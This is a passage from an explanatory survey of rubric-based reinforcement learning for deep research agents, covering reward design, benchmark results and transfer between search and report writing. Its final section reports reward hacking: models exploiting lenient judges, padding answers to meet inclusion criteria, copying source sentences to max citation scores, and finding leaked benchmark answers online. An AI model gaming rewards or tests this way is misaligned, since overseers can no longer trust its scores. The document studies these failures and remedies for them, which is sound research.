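4. *Score and update.* A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges the reports on the old and new criteria together, and training updates the agent.
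5. *Prune.* The program drops any added criterion on which all the reports scored alike. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five for the next time the question comes up.

For about 4,000 of the questions, an existing dataset supplied the initial criteria, so the team skipped the search in step 1.

The ranking favours criteria that split the group evenly. The standard deviation is 0.5 if four of the eight reports meet a criterion, but 0.33 if only one does. Pruning also removes criteria that no report met, even though these may describe what the reports lack. GPT-4.1 can propose such a criterion again, since each question came up about 14 times during training.

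A small experiment illustrates why it helps to add criteria during training. Shao and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on one request, for a survey of a technique that lets language models use retrieved documents. The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper on the technique. Some responses contained Python code, which this criterion did not penalize. Comparing responses produced a new criterion penalizing irrelevant code, and code became rarer as training continued.

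### What the rubric writer knows

GPT-4.1 can help set the criteria for a good report, even though it is a poor deep research agent according to Shao and colleagues, because it receives the search results from every attempt. The agent had only the results from a single attempt when it wrote each report. Suppose three of eight attempts at the physician's question find a laboratory study of the variant and five don't. GPT-4.1 can use the search results from those three to add a criterion that a report should state what the study found. The judge can then mark down the other five without any knowledge of genetics, because it only has to compare each report with the criterion.

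The team tested whether the method depends on a stronger model by using Qwen3-8B, the model it had started training from, as both rubric writer and judge. After 1,000 training steps, the agent averaged 58.3 on the four long-answer benchmarks, compared with 59.6 when GPT models filled both roles. The scores were this close even though Qwen3-8B worked only from the finished reports, because the search results didn't fit in its context window. So most of the benefit doesn't come from copying a more capable model's preferences.

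If the initial search and all eight attempts miss the laboratory study, there will still be no criterion about it. If the attempts find a page with a mistake on it, GPT-4.1 may turn the mistake into a criterion. A check of the evolving criteria found no factual errors, but the checker was a language model with a search tool, and it didn't count claims it couldn't verify.

### Rewards for citations, format and searching

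Shao and colleagues add three smaller rewards to the rubric score. For the citation reward, a program splits the report into claims, and a judge model compares each cited claim with the passage it cites. Recall is 1 if the passage fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the passage is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation gets a recall of 1 if the judge decides that it doesn't need one, and 0 otherwise, with a precision of 1 in both cases. The F1 formula combines the two numbers for each claim, and the reward is

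$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over all claims and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of citation marks that point to a passage the agent really retrieved.

Say a report makes three claims. One cited source fully supports the first claim, another partly supports the second, and the third claim needs a citation but has none. The F1 scores are 1, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.56. If both citation marks are valid, the reward is $0.6 \times 0.56 + 0.4 \approx 0.73$. A report whose citations all point to real but irrelevant passages would still get 0.4.

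The other two rewards need no judge. The format reward gives 0.5 for a properly marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search query. The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, up to a maximum of 1, so searches after the third don't increase it.

### What training on these scores achieved

The main run lasted 70 days and took 4,000 steps, each with 32 questions and eight reports per question, so the agent wrote about a million reports. It used 27,000 processor-hours, compared with 136 for the imitation stage before it. Adding processors wouldn't have made it much faster, because the search services limited how many requests the team could send.

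The average score on the four benchmarks rose to 65.6. Shao and colleagues report a starting average of 53.9, but the four starting scores they list average 54.5, so the gain was probably closer to 11 points than 12.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Scientific literature | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | Health | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | Academic research | 68.5 | 75.7 |
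| DeepResearch Bench | General topics | 39.0 | 45.4 |

Much of the largest gain, 16 points on the literature score, came from better citations. The score averages four measures, two of which concern citations. Citation precision rose by 25.2 points and citation recall by 20.0, which together added 11.3 points to the average. The gain on HealthBench is better evidence that the reports themselves improved, because human experts wrote its criteria and the agent had trained mostly on criteria written by models.

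The team concludes that the rubrics produced the improvement, not the smaller rewards. After 650 steps, it split one run into two branches and continued both for another 650, keeping the citation reward in only one. The branch without the reward averaged 61.2 and the branch with it 60.6. But both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. In the main run, the team also turned this reward off after 650 steps, but the citations got worse and it had to turn the reward back on for the last 650. So the citation reward seems to have mattered for citations, even if other rewards did more for the average.

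Evolving criteria outperformed the initial criteria alone by up to two points, and the gap widened during training. This is a modest gain for a fairly complicated procedure.

These results also suggest that rewarding reports can change how much an agent searches, but doesn't always make it search more. In the main run, the number of tool calls fell at first, then rose slowly, then fell again after thousands of steps. The model may have first dropped unhelpful habits copied from GPT-5, and later adjusted to the limits on length and tool calls. The version that skipped imitation made far more tool calls than the main version, though it scored lower on the benchmarks. Since the search reward stops at three searches, the rubric rewards may have encouraged some of that extra searching.

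### Writing the criteria before the question

A rubric writer who starts from someone else's question has to guess what a complete answer would include. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by collecting the evidence first and then writing the question and its criteria together. BrowseComp similarly starts from an answer and works back to a question.

Their program picks a topic, such as antisense therapy, and retrieves documents about it. A language model then proposes narrower questions about, for instance, risks, alternatives and trial results, and the program retrieves documents for each of those. It repeats this until it has an "evidence tree" with three levels below the topic and an average of 39 questions at the ends of its branches. The model combines about five of these into one research question and uses the evidence to write roughly seven criteria. A second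 model, GPT-5.1, checks each question and its criteria. It revised 91.5% of these sets, mostly because the question and the criteria didn't match, and discarded 7.9%.

This produced 9,064 questions with rubrics. Since each question asks for what its rubric covers, a report is unlikely to lose reward for omitting something the question didn't ask for. But the questions reflect what is in Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, not what people want to know. Many of Shao and colleagues' questions, by contrast, came from real users.

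Both teams varied the source of the criteria and kept the rest of the training the same. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks for Shao and colleagues and three for Zhu and colleagues, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Source of the criteria | Shao and colleagues, 500 steps | Zhu and colleagues, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 54.8 | not tested |
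| Written by a model from memory | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| Written after searching for the question | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Written from an evidence tree | not tested | 67.1 |

Criteria written after a search did better than criteria written from memory in one team's experiment and worse in the other's. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues' questions combine several subtopics, so a single search may find evidence on only some of them. The differences are also small enough that chance could explain them.

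In Shao and colleagues' column, the literature score rose by 7 to 10 points with all three kinds of rubric, while the other three scores mostly fell. The citation reward probably caused much of that rise, since citations make up half of the literature score. The runs also used only questions about scientific literature. For both reasons, the averages are weaker evidence about which rubric is best than they appear.

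Zhu and colleagues also tested their rubrics without training a model. They made a second version of each of 750 reports, replacing three to five facts with plausible errors, such as a wrong date or a removed "not". The judge scored the correct version higher 93.9% of the time with rubrics from evidence trees and 86.8% with rubrics written after a search. This is good evidence that evidence-tree rubrics help detect factual errors, but it doesn't show whether they help detect weak arguments.

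After 140 training steps, Zhu and colleagues' agent averaged 68.3 on the three benchmarks. Shao and colleagues' agent scored 68.2 at step 1,900 of its training. Zhu and colleagues say they matched it with about a thirteenth of the processor-hours. But some of that saving came from searching stored documents instead of the live web, and the teams used different processors, so the number of reports written is a fairer measure. Zhu and colleagues' agent wrote about a seventh as many. Shao and colleagues' finished agent scored higher, averaging 69.8 on the same benchmarks, although the two teams didn't use identical sets of questions.

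### Learning what experts prefer

The simplest rubric is a list of facts, sometimes called nuggets, that a good report should contain. Shao and colleagues grade final answers to their gene-variant questions this way. Each question has one to three key facts that medical experts agreed on, and the score is the share of those facts the report includes. A question with one short answer can be graded with a single-nugget rubric. Nuggets are easy to check, but they don't measure how well a report weighs the facts or whether a busy reader could use it.

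Experts can judge those qualities by comparing reports, even if they struggle to write down criteria. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 pairs of reports. At least three experts, from a pool of 16 with master's degrees or higher, chose the better report in each pair. The team used pairs in which both reports were good, because easy choices would teach a model little about finer differences.

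It then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write rubrics. The model writes several rubrics for a question, and a judge scores both reports against each one. Each rubric can then be checked against the experts' votes. It earns +1 if the report they preferred gets the higher score, and −1 if it doesn't. The reward also includes a penalty for faulty formatting and a bonus for rubrics that another judge considers clear and complete.

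On pairs the model hadn't trained on, its rubrics agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics written by GPT-5 and 48.8% for a general rubric written by people, which is about the rate expected by chance. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. A very good rubric could exceed that limit, however, because a majority vote is less erratic than one expert's opinion. The experts agreed most on law and science and least on the arts and daily life, so their judgments are a less reliable standard on more subjective topics.

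Even a grader that is right only 65.7% of the time can be good enough for training, since random errors only slow training down. In every 100 comparisons, it picks the better report about 31 more times than the worse one, against 22 more times with GPT-5's rubrics. The reports in a training run may also differ more than these closely matched pairs, which would make them easier to rank.

Lv and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch to write reports. Before training, the model scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench in a scaffold where it alternates between searching, updating its notes and drafting. Training raised the score to 42.9 with a general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned rubrics. The gain from the learned rubrics is surprisingly large for a rubric writer only five points more accurate than GPT-5. Chance differences between runs may have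 contributed, or GPT-5's rubrics may have had consistent biases that accuracy on pairs doesn't reveal.

Judging was expensive. The team used 32 processors to train its research agents, and another 192 to run the judge model.

### How much of the reward is checkable?

A program can check some parts of these rewards on its own, such as whether a citation mark points to a retrieved page. For other parts, a judge model compares the report with a stated fact or a source. The judge can make mistakes, but a person could catch them by reading the same text. For the remaining parts, the judge gives an opinion, such as whether a report compares treatments or merely lists them.

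Zhu and colleagues publish enough detail to estimate the size of each part. Their total reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

They label 58.4% of their criteria as factual, meaning the report should state information that specific documents support. The other 41.6% are logical criteria about comparison, synthesis or reasoning. The table is based on the assumption that both kinds have the same average weight within the rubric.

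| Part of the reward | Share of the total | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the output | 20% | By a program |
| Number of searches | 10% | By a program |
| Form of the citations | 8% | By a program |
| Support for claims in the cited sources | 12% | By a judge, mostly against the source |
| Factual criteria | 29% | By a judge, against a stated fact and its evidence |
| Logical criteria | 21% | By a judge's opinion |

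By the strictest standard, which counts only what a program can calculate, 38% of the reward is checkable. The figure is 79% if checks against facts and sources also count. Similarly, 52% of Shao and colleagues' evolving criteria and 56% of their initial ones require specific facts.

These shares overstate the influence of the simplest checks. Each part of the reward affects training only while reports score differently on it. Shao and colleagues found that their format reward reached its maximum early, and in Zhu and colleagues' system, the search reward peaks at six tool calls. Once every report earns full marks for format and searching, 30% of the reward no longer affects training. Of the remainder, a program checks 11%, a judge checks 59% against facts or sources, and 30% depends on the judge's opinion.

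The factual checks also depend on an earlier judgement about which facts matter. Zhu and colleagues' model kept about five of the 39 narrow questions in each tree, and a different choice would have rewarded different reports. In the physician's case, a judge can easily check whether a report mentions a drug's side effects, but someone still has to decide whether side effects belong in the rubric and how many points they are worth compared with the laboratory evidence.

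## Does skill at checkable search carry over to writing reports?

Grading reports against rubrics is slow and expensive. Questions with known answers are much cheaper to grade, and developers have trained most open research agents almost entirely on these. If that training also made the agents good at writing reports, developers would hardly need rubrics.

Shao and colleagues made the most direct published comparison. They asked several of these agents for long answers and compared them with their own agent, DR Tulu-8B, which had practised on open-ended questions. They used four benchmarks:

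- *ScholarQA-CS2* has 100 questions that call for a synthesis of scientific papers.
- *HealthBench* asks questions that arise in medical conversations. Harmful statements lose points, so a score can fall below zero.
- *ResearchQA* takes its questions and rubrics from academic survey articles in 75 fields.
- *DeepResearch Bench* has 100 research requests on general topics, and a judge model rates the reports for coverage, depth, following instructions and readability.

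The table gives each agent's average. The number in an agent's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The last column leaves out the citation scores.

| Agent | Published average | Without citation scores |
|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| Search-R1-7B | 14.9 | 20.4 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 44.4 | 55.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 50.0 | 61.6 |
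| DR Tulu-8B after imitation only | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| DR Tulu-8B, finished | 65.6 | 67.4 |

Judging by the published averages, the agent trained on reports is much better than the others, and the two 7B agents can hardly write a report. But the agents differ in much more than whether they trained on short answers or reports.

### How much of the gap is about citations?

None of the first four agents in the table produces citations, so each gets zero for half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 46.5 on this benchmark and DR Tulu scored 88.3, but their scores on the content rubric were much closer, at 89.5 and 92.4.

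Without the citation measures, DR Tulu's overall lead over Tongyi DeepResearch falls from 15.6 points to 5.8, and Tongyi DeepResearch scores higher than the imitation-only version of DR Tulu, which had learned from about 10,000 examples of long answers. The citation scores of zero are fair to the reports, because a report without citations is worse for a reader who needs to check it. But they are weak evidence of the quality of the research behind the reports. A reward for a short answer doesn't depend on citations, so these agents had no reason to learn to cite sources.

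Citations don't explain the very low scores of Search-R1 and ASearcher. ASearcher's answers on scientific literature scored 94.0 for relevance but only 13.7 on the rubric, so they were relevant but covered very little. Both agents are built on older base models, and they may have learned to give short answers.

Another open agent, WebThinker-32B, shows how much that habit can matter. With the same training, it averaged 28.9 in its ordinary mode and 50.2 in a hand-built pipeline for writing reports. Its answers on scientific literature were 48 times as long in the pipeline. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model without WebThinker's training, averaged 48.1 in the same pipeline. An agent that searches well can therefore still score low on reports because it stops writing too early.

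There are other reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Shao and colleagues built the winning agent, DR Tulu, and some of its training questions came from the same kind of scientific reading that ScholarQA-CS2 tests. DR Tulu also had a dedicated search engine for papers, which most of its rivals lacked. The team replaced the model that summarises web pages for Tongyi DeepResearch and WebExplorer with the small Qwen3-8B, which DR Tulu also used. This made conditions more equal, but it may have held back agents designed to work with a better summariser.

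### Comparing agents with their own starting points

A better measure of transfer is how much an agent improved on its own base model. WebExplorer-8B appears to start from Qwen3-8B, as DR Tulu does, so the two can share a baseline. For ScholarQA-CS2, the table uses only the rubric score so that citations don't affect the comparison.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, one search | Qwen3-8B, search loop | WebExplorer-8B | DR Tulu-8B |
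|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2, rubric only | 69.2 | 42.8 | 78.6 | 92.4 |
| HealthBench | 16.5 | 5.9 | 33.7 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 56.1 | 46.3 | 64.8 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 33.3 | 18.2 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| Average | 43.8 | 28.3 | 53.5 | 66.6 |

WebExplorer scored higher than its apparent base model, Qwen3-8B, on all four benchmarks, so practice on short answers seems to carry over to long ones. How much carries over depends on the baseline. WebExplorer's improvement was about two-thirds of DR Tulu's when measured against Qwen3-8B running in a loop, but only about two-fifths when measured against Qwen3-8B doing a single search, which gave better results than the loop. Some of what WebExplorer learned from short answers was apparently how to run the loop without making the report worse.

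The ideal experiment would use reinforcement learning to train three copies of one base model, one on short answers, one on reports and one on both. Lv and colleagues come closest. They give DeepResearch Bench results for two models before and after training them on reports. The first is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model, and the second is Tongyi DeepResearch, which appears to come from the same family and had already learned to search. All four versions ran in the same simple loop.

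| Model | Trained on reports? | Coverage | Depth | Following instructions | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | 33.8 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 38.5 | 37.9 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | No | 39.5 | 34.4 | 46.2 | 44.3 | 40.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Yes | 43.4 | 42.5 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 45.2 |

Search training alone is associated with a gain of 5.5 points, and report training alone with a gain of 6.0. The gain with both is 10.2, close to the sum of 11.5. This suggests that the two kinds of training teach different skills, because otherwise the second should have added much less.

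The biggest difference is in the depth score, which report training raised by about 8 points for both models and search training raised by 4.5. Shao and colleagues' results show the same pattern. DR Tulu beat Tongyi DeepResearch by 10.2 points on depth and 5.1 on coverage but trailed it by 3.0 on readability. Practice on short answers therefore seems to produce readable but relatively shallow reports.

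This comparison is an imperfect experiment because Tongyi DeepResearch differs from Qwen3-30B-A3B in everything Alibaba did to it, including training on examples of agents at work. The benchmark also has only 100 requests, so a difference of a point or two means little.

Lv and colleagues also trained both models on reports in their more elaborate note-taking scaffold. Tongyi DeepResearch then averaged 39 tool calls per request and scored 49.3, while Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 20 and scored 47.2. Tongyi DeepResearch's experience made it search about twice as much, but once both models had a good scaffold and practice at reports, it scored only about two points higher.

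Shao and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, but it tested only training by imitation. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on example trajectories for long answers, for short answers, and for both. The model did much worse on all the long-answer benchmarks when the long-answer examples were left out. Removing the short-answer examples lowered its short-answer accuracy but barely affected its reports.

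This seems to conflict with Lv and colleagues' results, in which search training still helped a model that also trained on reports. The difficulty of the short questions may explain the difference. Most of the short-answer examples in Shao and colleagues' set needed only two to four tool calls, about as many as the long ones, so a model trained to imitate the long trajectories had probably already learned to do that much searching. Tongyi DeepResearch had been trained on much harder searches.

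Huawei's agent, which did well on BrowseComp, also scored 52.55 on DeepResearch Bench, according to *SearchArt*, so one model can be good at both search and report writing. However, it had trained on research tasks and everyday user requests as well as search questions. For reports, the model also ran in a separate scaffold, in which a planner outlines the report and collects evidence before a writer drafts the chapters. The benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell how much training on search questions helped with the reports.

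### Does practice on reports help with short answers?

Skill also carries over from writing reports to checkable search. During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu was trained only on open-ended questions, but its average accuracy on three sets of short-answer questions rose by 3.3 points.

| Question set | After imitation | After reinforcement learning on long answers |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5 | 75.9 |
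| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 | 39.0 |
| Average | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, whose questions require an agent to navigate websites. The score hardly changed on SimpleQA, which tests single facts. This is roughly what we would expect if practice on reports improved the agent's searching, since better searching should help most when the answer is hard to reach. Shao and colleagues tested a random sample of 1,000 questions from each of the other two sets, so the small changes there could be due to chance.

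Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) report a similar transfer in *RubricEM*. They also started from Qwen3-8B and used only long-answer requests for reinforcement learning. Their method divides each attempt into planning, research, review and answer. A judge model scores every stage, and earlier stages also get credit for the later work they made possible. Good research could earn a reward even if the final report was poor, which may help the skill carry over to short questions. On long answers, this method did better on average than scoring only the final answer, which is also some evidence for Ought's idea of scoring steps.

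In both projects, the imitation stage included short-answer examples. Reinforcement learning on reports may therefore have strengthened a skill the model already had, and it might do less for a model never trained on short questions.

### Finding one answer and covering a subject

An agent looking for a single answer can stop when it finds a candidate that fits all the clues, but an agent writing a report has no such stopping point because there could always be another relevant study. Google's benchmark DeepSearchQA falls between the two, because many of its tasks ask for a complete list, such as all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

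*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between finding an answer and finding all of them the "comprehensiveness gap". To complete a list, an agent may have to combine many incomplete sources. It also has to notice when two names refer to the same thing and decide when to stop searching. Deciding when to stop is hard because a search that finds nothing new could mean that the list is complete or that the query was bad.

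The benchmark's F1 score measures overlap in list items rather than words. For example, the correct list might have ten companies. An agent that names eight of them and nothing else gets 0.89, and one that names all ten plus five wrong ones gets 0.80, but neither answer counts as fully correct.

In results from early 2026, Google's own agent got 66.1% of tasks fully right and averaged an F1 score of 81.9. In another 10.3% of tasks, it found every correct item but also included wrong ones. It found only part of the answer in about 14% and nothing correct in the remaining 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro got 65.2% fully right, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's specialised o3 deep research model got 44.2% fully right, compared with 59.4% for the company's general model, GPT-5. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures don't show the current gap.

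Some of the failures came from a lack of persistence. One task asked which American airports had improved their punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, said it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Google's agent found the same file, kept looking elsewhere, and got part of the answer. Persistence had little to do with other failures, such as when GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those the question had excluded.

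DeepSearchQA is still a checkable test, since every task has an answer key. A developer could use the F1 score for a list as a reward, which would train an agent to find everything that belongs on the list and leave out what doesn't. Checkable training could therefore go beyond single answers and teach a model to cover a subject, provided that somebody can write down in advance what complete coverage would include.

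Listing every registered trial for this type of migraine might be such a task for the physician. But to compare treatments, the agent must also decide whether to include a drug tested only on cells, and whether one small trial outweighs several laboratory studies. Practice at finding trials makes the agent better informed about both questions, and the results for WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch suggest that it will also write a better report. But that practice gives the agent no feedback on how it weighs the evidence, which may be why training on reports made the largest difference to depth.

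## How can an agent score well without doing better research?

Almost all the evidence that training produces better research agents consists of scores, and a score can rise without any improvement in the research. A judge model might give credit for something the report doesn't contain. The rubric might leave out something important, so that a worse report scores higher even if the judge makes no mistakes. The agent might also find the test's answers on the web or remember them. If training teaches a model to benefit from a lenient judge or an incomplete rubric, that is reward hacking. Leaked answers can raise a score without any training.

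Shao and colleagues saw in their own training runs that a higher reward didn't necessarily mean better benchmark results.

### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent improvement came from its judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with one judge model scoring the answers against rubrics. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but their scores had no effect on training. If the two sets of scores diverge, the difference must come from the judges.

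The model wrote its answers without searching, so this was not deep research. But the training method was similar to the one Shao and colleagues used, and some of the questions came from ResearchQA, one of their benchmarks.

The team compared a weak training judge with a strong one. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with the majority of the three reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met, and calculated how much of this new credit was undeserved:

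$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end of the medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for things that all three stronger models marked as missing. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

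The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, a judge gave full credit to a report that met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require the physician's report to state what the gene variant does to the protein and to cite a study on patients' cells, but the report does only one of these. In the second, a judge gave credit for something the report only implied, such as a warning. In the third, a judge accepted a sentence on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as often.

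Mahmoud and colleagues' judges marked all the criteria in one pass, each as met or not met. Shao and colleagues had each criterion judged separately and allowed half credit. Their method may be harder to exploit, but neither team compared the two.

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature:

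$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The four features were specific words, a specific format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health. In six of the eight combinations, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

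### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A better judge can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model they had trained with the strong judge and had the three reference models compare its answers with the original model's. The trained model won on 85.8% of prompts when the reference models judged by the rubric, but the original model won on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. If both figures cover the same prompts, the winner changed on at least 64% of them.

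Both results can be correct because they measure different things. A rubric for the physician's question might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine for covering particular topics and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate report that covers five topics would score 6 out of 10, while a long report that covers eight but gives a wrong dose would score 8. A judge that follows the rubric has to prefer the long report. A physician would probably prefer the short one, because the wrong dose matters more than three additional topics.

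The real rubrics were about as lopsided, with 90.2% of the weight on criteria that reward an answer for including something and 8.6% on criteria about avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and contained more false claims. The reference models also rated the answers on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Completeness ratings rose by 1.07 points, but ratings for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

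The reference models may favor short answers, so their verdict without the rubric isn't necessarily right. A reader who wanted a thorough survey might agree with the rubric. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, and they describe the link between inclusion criteria and worse answers as a correlation.

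Having experts write the criteria reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and 76.1% of the weight still rewards including something. Shao and colleagues' agent gained nearly 15 points on HealthBench, but some of that gain may have come from covering more topics, even if the reports didn't otherwise improve.

Deep research agents can also exploit citation scores by copying sentences word for word from their sources, as Shao and colleagues point out. A judge that compares a copied sentence with the cited passage will correctly find that the passage supports it. A report made entirely of copied sentences could therefore get a perfect citation score without comparing any two treatments.

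### Remedies and their costs

Shao and colleagues use evolving criteria, which can be changed during training to penalise copying. The rubric writer receives eight reports on the same question and can add a negative criterion when some of them copy. It has to do this fairly early, because if all eight reports copy, they all lose the same points and the criterion no longer affects which report training favours. Evolving criteria raised average scores by up to two points, but that figure covers positive and negative criteria together, so it doesn't show how well the method prevents copying.

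*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric's criteria unchanged but ignores a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose a model has learned to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies a criterion about organisation whatever the content. With dropout, training rewards that habit only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many respects still scores well. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately, because otherwise a near-duplicate left in the rubric could still reward the habit.

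The team scored its models with both a cheap training judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. Without dropout, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, dropping half the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

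Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would lose little by not using it. But the peak is hard to recognise without a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need one. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure closely followed the reference judges' scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues propose an agent that searches the training log for the step at which hacking began. Their planted biases are useful for testing such detectors because the researchers know which shortcut to look for and can tell when it appeared.

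Dropout can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find them before training begins. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that gets full marks, and a second model confirms that the answer is bad. A third revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

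Rubrics revised this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Most of that gain disappeared when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer. Models trained on these rubrics did better than their rivals even after the graders adjusted for length and style, which is indirect evidence that the method prevents hacking. The tests covered chat, mathematics, code and similar tasks, not research reports. The method starts with only the question, so it would probably also need a search to handle the physician's question. Without one, the attacking model might not know which recommendations the evidence rules out.

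| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Judge's mistakes | Undeserved share of new medical credit stayed at 15–21%, instead of rising to 65% | A more expensive judge for every answer |
| Rubric Dropout (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | Mainly judge's mistakes | Late in training, up to 3 points higher on HealthBench and 7 on ResearchQA | No extra judge calls |
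| Evolving criteria (Shao and colleagues) | Missing criteria | Up to 2 points, with positive and negative criteria together | One more call to the rubric writer per question at each step, about 128,000 in the main run |
| RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) | Missing or vague criteria | 3.1 points above the best rival at picking the better answer; best in 13 of 15 training comparisons | Up to seven rounds of model calls per rubric, once, before training |

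The effects aren't comparable across rows because the tests differ. Developers should probably combine the remedies, since none deals fully with both bad judging and missing criteria.

### Answers that are already online

An agent can score well by finding the answers in a copy of the test, and even a perfect grader can't distinguish those answers from ones the agent worked out itself. OpenAI therefore blocked several websites before testing deep research on GAIA, whose answers had "widely leaked online".

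Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, estimated how much such leaks affect BrowseComp scores. They checked five open models' runs for searches and page visits that led to benchmark material, including answer keys and records of other agents' solutions, and found them in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs. Blocking access to this material lowered the models' overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points. The most affected model, Agents-A1, answered 91.6% of questions correctly in runs with leaked material, but only 46.5% of the same questions after access was blocked.

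Leaks of this size can't explain how agents went from almost no correct answers on BrowseComp to more than 60%, but they can change a ranking. Agents-A1 scored above Pang and colleagues' own agent before the blocking (63.4 against 61.6) and below it afterwards (58.3 against 61.6). The team had an interest in that result, but blocking is needed whichever agent comes out ahead. A five-point leak could also account for much of the improvement that some papers report for their training methods, such as the nine-point gain in *SearchArt*. Training an agent to search better might also make it better at finding leaked answers.

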